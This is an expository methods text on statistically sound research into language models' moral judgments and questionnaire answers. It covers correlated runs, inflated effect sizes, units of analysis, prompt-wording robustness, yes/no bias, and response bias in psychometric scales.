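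A ρ of 0.95 is realistic. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale and measured the probability of each model's most likely answer. This probability averaged about 1.00 for Qwen-3.7-Max, 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude's most likely answers were spread evenly over the seven points, which implies a variance of about 4 between dilemmas. If its other answers were one point away, the variance between runs was only about 0.02, so ρ would be above 0.99. Wang and Koch clustered their standard errors by dilemma to account for correlation between answers to the same dilemma.

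### Low variance and enormous effects

Low variance between runs also distorts effect sizes. Psychologists often report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. In human studies, d measures how large an effect is compared with the differences between individuals, but across runs of a model it depends partly on the temperature setting.

Take the earlier example, in which a model at temperature 1 rated the nurse 5, 6 or 7 with probabilities 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. Suppose that these become 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 if the patient wakes up and weeps. The size of the effect then depends on the temperature:

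| Temperature | Difference in average rating | Standard deviation | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 32 |
| Greedy | 1.00 | 0 | undefined |

Every row comes from the same network. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, a difference of 0.70 would give a d of only 0.47.

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real output. They used four models to simulate 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with large human samples. Each model produced 1,000 responses per study at each of several temperatures. Twelve effect sizes at the two lowest temperatures (0.1 and 0.5) were above 4.0, and the largest was 21.6. No effect size in the Many Labs project, including those from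 the original studies, was above 2.0. In three cases, changing the temperature turned a significant positive effect into a significant negative one.

Scale points are therefore a better unit for reporting differences between runs. In the nurse example, the difference in points rises by less than 50% as the temperature falls from 1 to 0.1, while d becomes almost 30 times larger. Raising the temperature until the spread resembles that of human respondents would not solve the problem, because the spread would still come from random sampling.

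### Run, vignette, persona or model

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the unit of observation (one answer), the experimental unit (the smallest thing a researcher samples or manipulates independently) and the unit of analysis (the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion). A person who reads 40 sentences in an experiment provides 40 observations but is only one participant. Treating dependent observations as independent is called pseudoreplication.

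A study of a language model could count any of four things as its sample:

| Unit | Population it samples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Answers one model could give to one prompt at one setting | Runs may be nearly identical |
| Vignette | Acts of the kind that the vignettes describe | Researchers rarely draw vignettes from a defined pool |
| Persona | Characters that one model can play | The characters may be stereotypes |
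| Model | Language models of some specified kind | Models share training data and ancestry |

The vignette is usually the best unit of analysis for testing whether a model's judgments depend on harm, because the claim concerns how the model judges different acts. Lin also recommends relying on independently sampled items when a study includes very few models. But vignettes can be related too. Ten stories about nurses who read diaries provide little more evidence than one, and a researcher who writes every vignette may keep returning to the same kinds of victim. It would be better to list the kinds of act that the claim covers and sample from each.

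Personas appear to supply the missing variation. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models each play 100 characters and answer the older questionnaire, the MFQ-30, as each one. They asked every question 10 times per character at a temperature of 0.1. The table shows typical standard deviations, in points on a scale from 0 to 5, for four of the models.

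| Model | Between runs of one persona | Between personas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Claude's figure of 0.009 would result if one of the 10 answers differed by a point in 3% of cases and all 10 were identical in the rest. Even for DeepSeek V3, the noisiest of the 15 models, ρ is roughly 0.84, so 1,000 answers to a question carry about as much information as 117 independent ones. Costa and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole personas when estimating their margins of error.

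Personas produce real variation, but only in what a model writes when told whom to play. One persona raised the average purity score across models from 1.95, the average without a persona, to 4.40, while another lowered it to 1.02. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that devout people see harm in sacrilege and also condemn it. When it plays devout and secular characters, its harm and wrongness ratings will correlate, much as they might among people. That correlation could come from the model's beliefs about people, even if harm plays no part in its own verdicts.

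Those beliefs may also be crude. In Münker's results, Llama 3.1 8B gave similar authority and loyalty scores for different countries, although people in those countries differ considerably on both. Lin describes research by Bisbee and colleagues in which ChatGPT reproduced average political attitudes but with too little variation, and some relationships between variables had the opposite sign from those in human data. Adding more personas can't correct such errors if they all rely on the same mistaken beliefs.

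Sampling several models avoids this difficulty and is necessary for any claim about language models in general. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that different models gave very different responses to novel items, so one model can't represent the rest.

Models are not independent of one another either. Costa and colleagues found that the company or product family a model belonged to explained 96% of the variation in how stable its answers were (on a logarithmic scale). Their 15 models came from six families, so on this measure they provide about as much information as six independent models. The dependence varies with the property being measured. Family explained only 54% of the variation in how strongly personas changed a model's answers, and this effect was not statistically significant with so few models.

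Model families also overlap, because developers train on much of the same public text and some train one model on another's output. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on text from its own R1 model. It is hard to say whether a study that includes it alongside Llama and R1 has three independent respondents, two, or something in between.

### Differences between respondents and differences within one

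The choice of unit also determines what a correlation means. The psychologist Peter Molenaar has argued that a structure found by comparing individuals need not exist within any one of them. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any given typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. The structures between and within individuals are guaranteed to match only under ergodicity, which requires that the same statistical process describe every individual and stay stable over time.

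The same can happen with harm and wrongness. Suppose three models give the nurse average harm ratings of 2, 4 and 6 and average wrongness ratings of 3, 5 and 6. The two ratings correlate strongly across models, even if they are unrelated across separate runs of each model. The correlation across models also doesn't determine whether one model's harm and wrongness ratings would correlate positively, negatively or not at all across 50 different acts.

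Researchers found the structure of most moral psychology questionnaires by comparing people. One model's answers to many vignettes have a structure within a single respondent. A difference between the two structures doesn't necessarily mean the model isn't humanlike, because a single person's answers might also differ from the group structure. A fairer comparison would use people who each rated many acts, such as the 169 Americans who rated 24 acts for Schein and colleagues. A researcher could calculate the relationship between harm and wrongness separately for each person and see where the model falls in that distribution. Factor analyses that treat runs or models as respondents raise further problems.

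### Counting the right things

The simplest remedy is to average the runs of each vignette and analyse the averages. A study with 20 vignettes then has 20 data points, whether the researcher runs each one 10 times or 1,000. Lin notes that this is mathematically equivalent to a more complicated multilevel analysis when every cluster is the same size. If each vignette has two versions, such as one where the patient weeps and another where the patient sleeps on, the researcher can subtract one average from the other and analyse the 20 differences. This removes baseline differences in how bad the acts are.

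A mixed model can handle several sources of variation at once. It combines fixed effects, which are the quantities that the researcher wants to estimate, with random effects, which treat the vignettes and other units in the study as samples from larger populations. For the effect of tears, it could be

rating = β₀ + β₁ · tears + vignette + prompt variant + model + error

where tears is 1 if the patient weeps and 0 otherwise. Each of the three named terms should include a random intercept, because some vignettes get higher ratings than others, and a random slope, because tears may matter more in some vignettes than in others. Prompt variants need their own term because rewording a question can change a model's answer even when rerunning it does not.

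In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four models read simulated social media feeds and then rate 100 statements for qualities such as truth and importance. Differences between statements accounted for 24% of the variance in the ratings, and differences between feeds for 25%. The statements weren't moral judgments, but the result suggests that a study with only one context could mistake the influence of that context for a property of the statements.

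They also estimated a random effect for repetitions of a simulation, which had a standard deviation of only 0.00008. This number measures how far all the ratings in one repetition move up or down together. It would be close to zero if the answers were identical, but also if each answer varied independently, so it doesn't support their conclusion that the models' answers were practically identical across repetitions. The remaining, unexplained variation had a standard deviation of 1.47 points. Finding out whether the answers repeat requires comparing them directly.

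The same reasoning applies to statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. Suppose a researcher tests every combination of V vignettes, P prompt variants and M models, with R runs of each version. If the effect of tears varies across these units with standard deviations τᵥ, τₚ and τₘ, and the units' influences simply add up, the variance of the estimated effect is

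Var(β₁) = τᵥ²/V + τₚ²/P + τₘ²/M + 2σₑ²/(VPMR)

More runs shrink only the last term. For example, a study with 20 vignettes, five variants, four models and 100 runs collects 80,000 answers. If τᵥ = 0.5, τₚ = 0.2, τₘ = 0.4 and σₑ = 0.6, its standard error is 0.246. Cutting the runs from 100 to five leaves 4,000 answers and a standard error of 0.247. Doubling the models to eight, still with five runs, reduces the standard error to 0.202.

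But four models are too few to estimate τₘ reliably. Lin suggests about 20 or more for a stable estimate and regards comparisons of fewer than five as essentially descriptive. A researcher with four models should report each one separately and limit the conclusions to those four. In the example, dropping the model term gives a standard error of 0.144 for the average effect across the four models. A study usually has 80% power when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors, so this one could detect an average effect of roughly 0.4 points in these four models.

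Repeated runs are still useful for measuring each model's answer to each prompt precisely. Lin suggests adding runs until the 95% interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as ±0.2 points. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, that takes about 35 runs.

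## Do a model's moral judgments survive changes in wording?

If a model's verdict on the diary-reading nurse depends on harm, the verdict should stay the same when a researcher rewords the vignette without changing what happened. It should also change when the researcher alters a morally relevant fact, for example by having the patient wake up and weep. We can call these requirements stability and responsiveness. A model can meet one and fail the other, as some invented wrongness ratings show:

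| Model | Sleeps, wording 1 | Sleeps, wording 2 | Weeps, wording 1 | Weeps, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and responsive | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Only stable | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only responsive | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The "only stable" model gives every act a 6. The "only responsive" model adds two points for the tears, but also two points for wording 2. A researcher who used wording 2 for the sleeping patient and wording 1 for the weeping one would see equal ratings from this second model and conclude that tears make no difference.

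### Option labels and order

In the Moral Machine experiment, people decide whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave such dilemmas to models including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models' preferences broadly matched people's. For example, both favored saving more lives and saving humans over pets.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment with a small version of Llama 2 and 50,000 dilemmas. With the original prompt they got almost the same preferences as Takemoto. Then they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and nearly every preference reversed. The model now either gave no valid answer or almost always chose (B).

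A model that always picked the second option appeared to prefer some victims over others because the software that generated the dilemmas had distributed the victims unevenly between the two options. Where the groups differed in size, the first option spared the larger group in 6,256 of 8,342 dilemmas, or 75%. Always choosing the first option would therefore look like a preference for saving more lives, and always choosing the second would look like the opposite.

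Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas and tested more models. One version of OLMo, an open model, chose "Case 2" 99% of the time and showed almost no preference on most attributes. Larger models did have preferences, so Oh and Demberg checked whether four of the open models gave the same answers under 16 versions of the prompt. The first three columns of figures show how many answers changed from the original prompt.

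| Model | Labels (A) and (B) | Options swapped | Instruction phrased as a question | Same answer under all 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 52% | 69% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 78% | 9% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 43% | 30% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 19% | 11% | 12.6% |

The last column is a severe test. If each of the other 15 prompts independently changed only 13% of answers, about 12% of dilemmas would get the same answer under all 16 prompts. Some of the changes must also come from random sampling, because Oh and Demberg used a temperature of 0.6. They didn't rerun the original prompt to measure how many.

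They conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. The results also fit a weaker explanation, that the models had slight preferences that a label could easily outweigh. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent about saving more lives and choosing humans over pets. When one option killed people and the other spared them, the models chose accurately across the prompts.

### "Yes" and "no"

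In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). When helping more people meant breaking a moral rule, the models favoured inaction (omission bias) more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 people, used logically equivalent versions of each question. Most models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no", whichever course of action that endorsed. Both biases reappeared in a third study with everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

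Only the preference for "no" is clearly a failure of stability. Omission bias could reflect a moral view, since many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But a single question can't separate omission bias from a preference for "no". If a model answers "no" to "Should a colleague report the nurse?", it may favour inaction or the word "no". To tell which, the researcher also has to ask whether the colleague should keep quiet.

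Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, describes such effects with a simple formula:

P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here P is the probability of a verdict, such as "the colleague should report the nurse", and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. We can read θ as how strongly the dilemma itself favours that verdict. The framing of the question adds or subtracts m, and s controls how decisive the model is. Huang reports that dividing by s is measurably different from changing the temperature, although the two look similar.

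Suppose m and s are both 1. If θ is 0.5, the model favours reporting with probability 0.82 under one framing and 0.38 under the other, so its usual verdict flips. If θ is 4, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95. The same bias can therefore reverse close decisions while hardly affecting clear ones.

Averaging the log-odds of the verdict across the two framings removes the bias. The log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), equal (θ + m)/s under one framing and (θ − m)/s under the other, so their average is θ/s, which does not depend on m. In the first example the average is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62 that the model favours reporting.

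To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning. According to Dolan, the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases strongly, but the version with only pre-training did not. Neither did Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that post-training for chat caused the biases, at least in this family of models.

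### Retelling the same story

Rewording a whole story is a broader test of stability. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in several ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault. The table shows how often each model's verdict on a rewritten post differed from its usual verdict on the original.

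| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence added, altered or removed | 7.5% |
| A cue such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Retold in the first person, without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Retold in the third person | 27.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
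| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the 7.5% of verdicts that changed after trivial edits as mostly random variation. That is plausible for DeepSeek V3, whose verdicts on the unedited posts differed across three runs in 13.4% of cases. It is less plausible for GPT-4.1, where the edits changed 7.3% of verdicts but the three runs disagreed in only 3.9% of cases. The comparison also understates the edits' effect, because three runs have more chances to disagree with one another than a single new verdict has to differ from the usual one.

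They attribute the larger effect of retelling to point of view. But people on this forum already write in the first person, and the first-person retelling still changed 21.3% of verdicts. Switching to the third person added only six percentage points. Most of the effect must therefore come from something else, such as losing the forum's style or replacing "Am I the asshole?" with "Am I at fault?" Those questions don't mean quite the same thing, since someone can be partly at fault without having behaved like an asshole.

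The last three rows come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of each type of verdict. In the full data, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and these were the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of unstable verdicts, which exaggerates how much the instructions matter compared with edits to the story. In the final row, the models had no instructions and wrote free-form advice, which a second model sorted into categories. This sorting may be unreliable, since two people who sorted a sample of the advice agreed on only 66% of it.

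Even so, asking a model to explain its verdict before giving it, rather than after, adds no facts to a story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. Changes to the instructions still altered 19.4% of their verdicts.

### Irrelevant text and the person asking

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put unrelated material before the dilemmas instead of rewording them. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. A text might describe a picnic or a foul smell, and the dilemma would follow, starting with "Later". They tested GPT-4.1 and three small models with three or four billion parameters each.

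In dilemmas with no clearly right answer, the texts shifted the probability of choosing an option by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. Where one option was clearly right, unpleasant texts lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing it by 30 points compared with no text. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered that probability by no more than about nine points in any model, so most of Llama's drop came from having any extra text at all.

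Emotional content mattered more when the models judged other people's behaviour. Unpleasant texts raised the probability that Gemma 3 4B would call an act wrong by 48 percentage points compared with no text, and by 53 compared with neutral text. In long Reddit posts, the direction of the effects varied by model.

In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) gave a simulated user one of 20 professions. In each conversation, the user first discussed ordinary work problems from that profession without expressing a moral view, then asked how wrong one of ten acts was on a scale from 0 to 100. They ran every combination of profession and act 30 times on each of two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for a total of 12,000 conversations.

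GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by 36 points between professions, and Gemini's varied by 22. The rating was typically higher for a debt collector than for a community organiser. Gemini's rating of killing stayed close to 99.5, but profession accounted for 11% of the variance in that rating because the total variance was so small. The conversations also differed in content, so a shift in ratings could come from those differences rather than the profession. Fourie and colleagues didn't include a comparison without a profession, because in pilot tests the models guessed one even when the user didn't mention it.

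### When wording carries information

Whether a shift in judgment is an error depends on what information the new wording adds. The labels "(A)" and "(B)" contain no information about who dies, so no judgment should depend on them. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a narrator add "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", which gave the model a reason to blame the narrator more, and they accept that changing the verdict may have been reasonable.

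Other wording carries information less directly. When a narrator said "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator rose by 1.9 percentage points. A person might also take such a statement as a sign that the narrator has left something out. Likewise, "breaking the law" could mean fraud, speeding or blocking a road during a protest. A model may assume a protest if a community organiser asks, and fraud if a debt collector does. It would then be rating two different acts, so different ratings could be correct.

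A researcher can test this explanation by stating the facts that the wording might imply. If a user's profession matters only because it suggests a type of crime, the ratings should converge once the prompt specifies the crime. If they still differ, the user's identity affects how the model judges the same act. In the nurse example, the researcher could state in both wordings that she knew the book was a private diary and that the patient never found out. Showing both versions to people also helps, because they may notice a difference in meaning that the researcher missed.

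### Small edits that change the facts

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.95, as Schröder and colleagues recount. Some took this as evidence that models could replace human participants. The scenarios came from published psychology studies, so the model may have seen them, or very similar text, in training.

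Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios by editing a few words in each. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the originals or the edited versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both. The table shows some average ratings from people and GPT-4o mini.

| Original and edit | People, original | People, edited | GPT-4o mini, original | GPT-4o mini, edited |
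|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Closed the elevator before an elderly neighbor / mosquito could get in | −2.36 | 1.22 | −3.47 | −3.28 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |

The edits changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 on the edited ones. People's own ratings of the original and edited scenarios correlated at 0.54. A model that matched people's ratings of the originals and kept the same ratings after the edits would therefore have had a correlation of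 0.54 with people on the edited scenarios, close to GPT-4o mini's 0.53.

The published averages also show why the original correlations were so high. People rated 16 of the 30 original acts clearly good and the other 14 clearly bad. Ratings of +3 for every good act and −3 for every bad one would correlate at 0.99 with people's ratings. A correlation that high shows that a model can tell good acts, such as rescuing a kitten, from bad ones, such as shaking a baby, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model's ratings reflect how much harm an act does.

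Some of the edited scenarios are absurd, such as a man who stops his wife from "leaving earth", and people disagreed about them more than about the originals. The models are also old by 2026 standards, so the results don't show that current models would miss the same edits. But a model that keeps its answer when a sentence changes slightly might be ignoring the sentence, so a stability test needs edits like these as a control.

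Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether the moral judgments of 22 models respond to context, using 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, someone can save hostages only by killing a gang leader. They made up to three changes to each dilemma: stating the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims the decision-maker's family or friends. To average out the effects of wording, they used three question formats, both orders of the options and ten repetitions.

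Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people who judged 20 of the dilemmas also became more willing. They responded most to closer relationships (12 points), followed by vivid suffering (11) and stated benefits (8), while most models responded most to stated benefits.

A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas didn't predict whether it would respond to the changes as they did. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model, agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, but its shifts in response to vivid suffering correlated with theirs at 0.61. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 50% and 0.20. These correlations are imprecise, however, because there were only 20 dilemmas. The 95% interval around 0.20 runs from about −0.27 to 0.59.

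The change that describes suffering comes closest to testing harm. It kept the outcomes fixed and added phrases like "terrified screams", so a shift in verdict could mean that the model estimated more suffering or reacted to the emotional language. Shaw and colleagues showed that emotional language can change verdicts even when it is irrelevant to the dilemma. A better test would include a control version with equally vivid language about something irrelevant, such as screams from a film in the next room.

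### How the choice of settings can produce a result

When small changes to a prompt alter the answers, researchers can influence their results, even unintentionally, through their choice of prompt. In the table of invented ratings at the start of this section, the effect of tears on the "only responsive" model could be zero, two or four points, depending on which wording is paired with which version of the story.

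Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured this problem in studies that use models in place of human participants. He simulated 85 people's answers to two questionnaires, one about racial attitudes and one about belief in a just world. He varied the model, the temperature or amount of reasoning, the demographic details in the prompt, and whether the model answered all the questions together, one scale at a time or one item at a time. The 252 resulting combinations, all of which a researcher could defend, differed widely in how well they reproduced the ranking of participants, the distribution of answers and the correlation between the questionnaires. Combinations that did well on one of these measures often did badly on another.

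He then repeated part of an influential study by Argyle and colleagues, which had compared the relationships between variables in simulated and human data, using 66 alternative combinations. The correlation between the two sets of relationships ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 depending on the combination, so a researcher who reported only one could have called the simulation either poor or excellent.

Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on a model whose verdicts don't depend on harm, and each prompt has a 5% chance of producing a significant effect. If the prompts were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The chance would be lower for related prompts, but still above 5%. Researchers can avoid this inflated error rate by choosing a set of prompts in advance, using every prompt with every version of each vignette, and treating prompt variants as a random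 effect.

### Consistent answers that are not valid

Inconsistent answers limit how valid a measure can be. Suppose a model's harm ratings under two wordings correlate at 0.49 across vignettes. If the errors under the two wordings are unrelated, ratings from one wording can correlate with the construct at no more than 0.7, the square root of 0.49. Even perfectly consistent ratings can be invalid, since a model could consistently react only to words like "cried" or "bled".

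De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found that consistency and validity diverged during training. They extracted 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. Gemma 4 4B, a small Google model, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred. They aimed to improve the model's moral judgment by teaching it to argue well.

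The trained model became more consistent on new dilemmas, but its judgment didn't improve:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the assumptions in a user's account | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

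The model scored its own acceptance of users' assumptions, but a larger model's scores also showed an increase. The fables test whether a model understands an allegory, which is only part of moral judgment. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found the same split between consistency and validity in both alternative versions of the training, but they studied one small model and ran each version once, so nobody knows how often it happens.

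The gain in consistency was also limited to verdicts. When the trained model compared pairs of human-written arguments, swapping their order changed its preference in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching firm verdicts may accept whatever premises are in the prompt. They got a similar result without training by putting four example answers in the prompt. The original model then changed its verdict in only 2.1% of cases when the options swapped places, but it accepted users' assumptions in 29% of posts.

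## Do a model's answers reflect the trait a questionnaire is meant to measure?

Questionnaires usually have several items for each trait. The MFQ-2, for example, has six about care, and researchers average the answers into one score. The average is useful only if the answers reflect something in common, and it measures care only if that something is care. A simple statistic can show that the answers are correlated, but showing why is much harder, and with language models the reason may have nothing to do with the trait.

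### Cronbach's alpha

The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability (how precisely a score measures whatever it measures). In its standardised form, it depends only on the number of items, n, and the average correlation between pairs of items, r̄:

α = n r̄ / (1 + (n − 1) r̄)

Alpha is 0 if the items are unrelated on average and 1 if they correlate perfectly. Six items with an average correlation of 0.30 have an alpha of 0.72, just above the conventional minimum of 0.70. Thirty items reach 0.77 with an average correlation of only 0.10. People's answers to the MFQ-30 often fall short of the minimum. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) used a sample of 1,282 Norwegians in which alpha ranged from 0.62 for care to 0.72 for purity.

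The formula for Cronbach's alpha uses the answers to the items but not their content. Suppose ten models ignore the questions, so that one answers 2 every time, another answers 4 every time, and so on. A model with a high answer to one item has a high answer to all of them, so every pair of items correlates perfectly and alpha is 1, even if half the items are about an unrelated topic.

Psychologists guard against this with reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of the trait. A scale for neuroticism might include "I worry about things", which is forward-keyed, and "I keep my cool", which is reverse-keyed. Before calculating alpha, researchers recode the reverse-keyed answers by subtracting them from 6 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that always answers 4 then scores 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the reverse-keyed items. Across the ten imaginary models, forward-keyed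 and recoded items now correlate at −1. With five items of each kind, 20 pairs correlate at 1 and 25 pairs at −1, so the average correlation is −0.11 and the scale no longer appears reliable.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis uses the whole table of correlations instead of the average. It extends the one-factor model to several latent constructs, or factors.

Exploratory factor analysis estimates how strongly each item loads on each factor. The researcher decides how many factors to keep, often those that account for more variance than a single item does, and names each factor after the items that load on it. If questions about suffering load on one factor and questions about patriotism on another, the names "care" and "loyalty" seem reasonable. But a factor on which every item loads could reflect either general moral concern or a habit of choosing high numbers.

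In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states beforehand which items belong to which factor. The program then finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, and fit indices measure how closely they do so. The comparative fit index (CFI), for instance, measures how much better the proposed structure fits than a model in which all items are unrelated. A perfect fit scores 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90.

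Principal component analysis is a related technique for summarising data. It finds the weighted sum of the items that varies most between respondents, then the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It doesn't assume that anything causes the answers.

All these methods need respondents who differ from one another. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models but left out alpha and factor analysis because they thought it was unclear how to construct a proper sample of models. Other researchers have used these analyses, treating either runs or whole models as respondents.

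### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat each model as one respondent. They describe an answer with this equation:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a 1-to-5 scale), θ (theta) is the respondent's level of the trait on the same scale, and k is the keying, which is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias, b, is the respondent's tendency to answer high or low regardless of what the item says, and ε is error. A higher θ raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, while a higher b raises both.

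If there are enough items for the errors to average out, a respondent's mean answers to the forward-keyed items (F) and the reverse-keyed items (R) are

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Solving these for the two unknowns gives

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model's mean answer is 4 on both the forward-keyed and the reverse-keyed neuroticism items, so it agrees both that it worries and that it keeps its cool. The estimated trait is 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3, the midpoint of the scale, and the estimated bias is (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1. The forward-keyed items alone would give this model a score of 4, and the reverse-keyed items alone would give it a score of 2 after reverse-scoring. The table compares this model with two other possible respondents.

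| Forward mean | Reverse mean | Estimated trait | Estimated bias | Score from forward items alone | Score from reverse items alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 5 |

The same equations show how much of the variation between respondents comes from bias. If trait and bias are unrelated across respondents, the covariance of F and R is σ_b² − σ_θ², the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Each mean has a variance of σ_b² + σ_θ². The correlation between F and R is therefore

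r = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

and rearranging gives the share of the variance due to bias:

σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_θ²) = (1 + r)/2

If r is −1, respondents differ only in the trait. If r is 1, they differ only in bias.

### Bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues applied this to 56 instruction-tuned models. Forty-six were open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary models from spring 2026, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. They used 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five came from a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, and 24 from a set of questionnaires and gambling tasks about risk. They presented each item in a fresh conversation and used greedy decoding for the main analysis. For comparison, they used earlier answers from 20,993 people on personality and 1,507 on risk.

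The Big Five scales have roughly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so they suit the test well. The table gives the correlation between F and R.

| Trait | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | 0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, bias accounts for (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% of the variation between models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% of the variation between people. Across the five traits, the figures are 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. Five models gave the same number for every item. Leaving them out lowers the models' correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74, which still implies a bias share of at least 77%.

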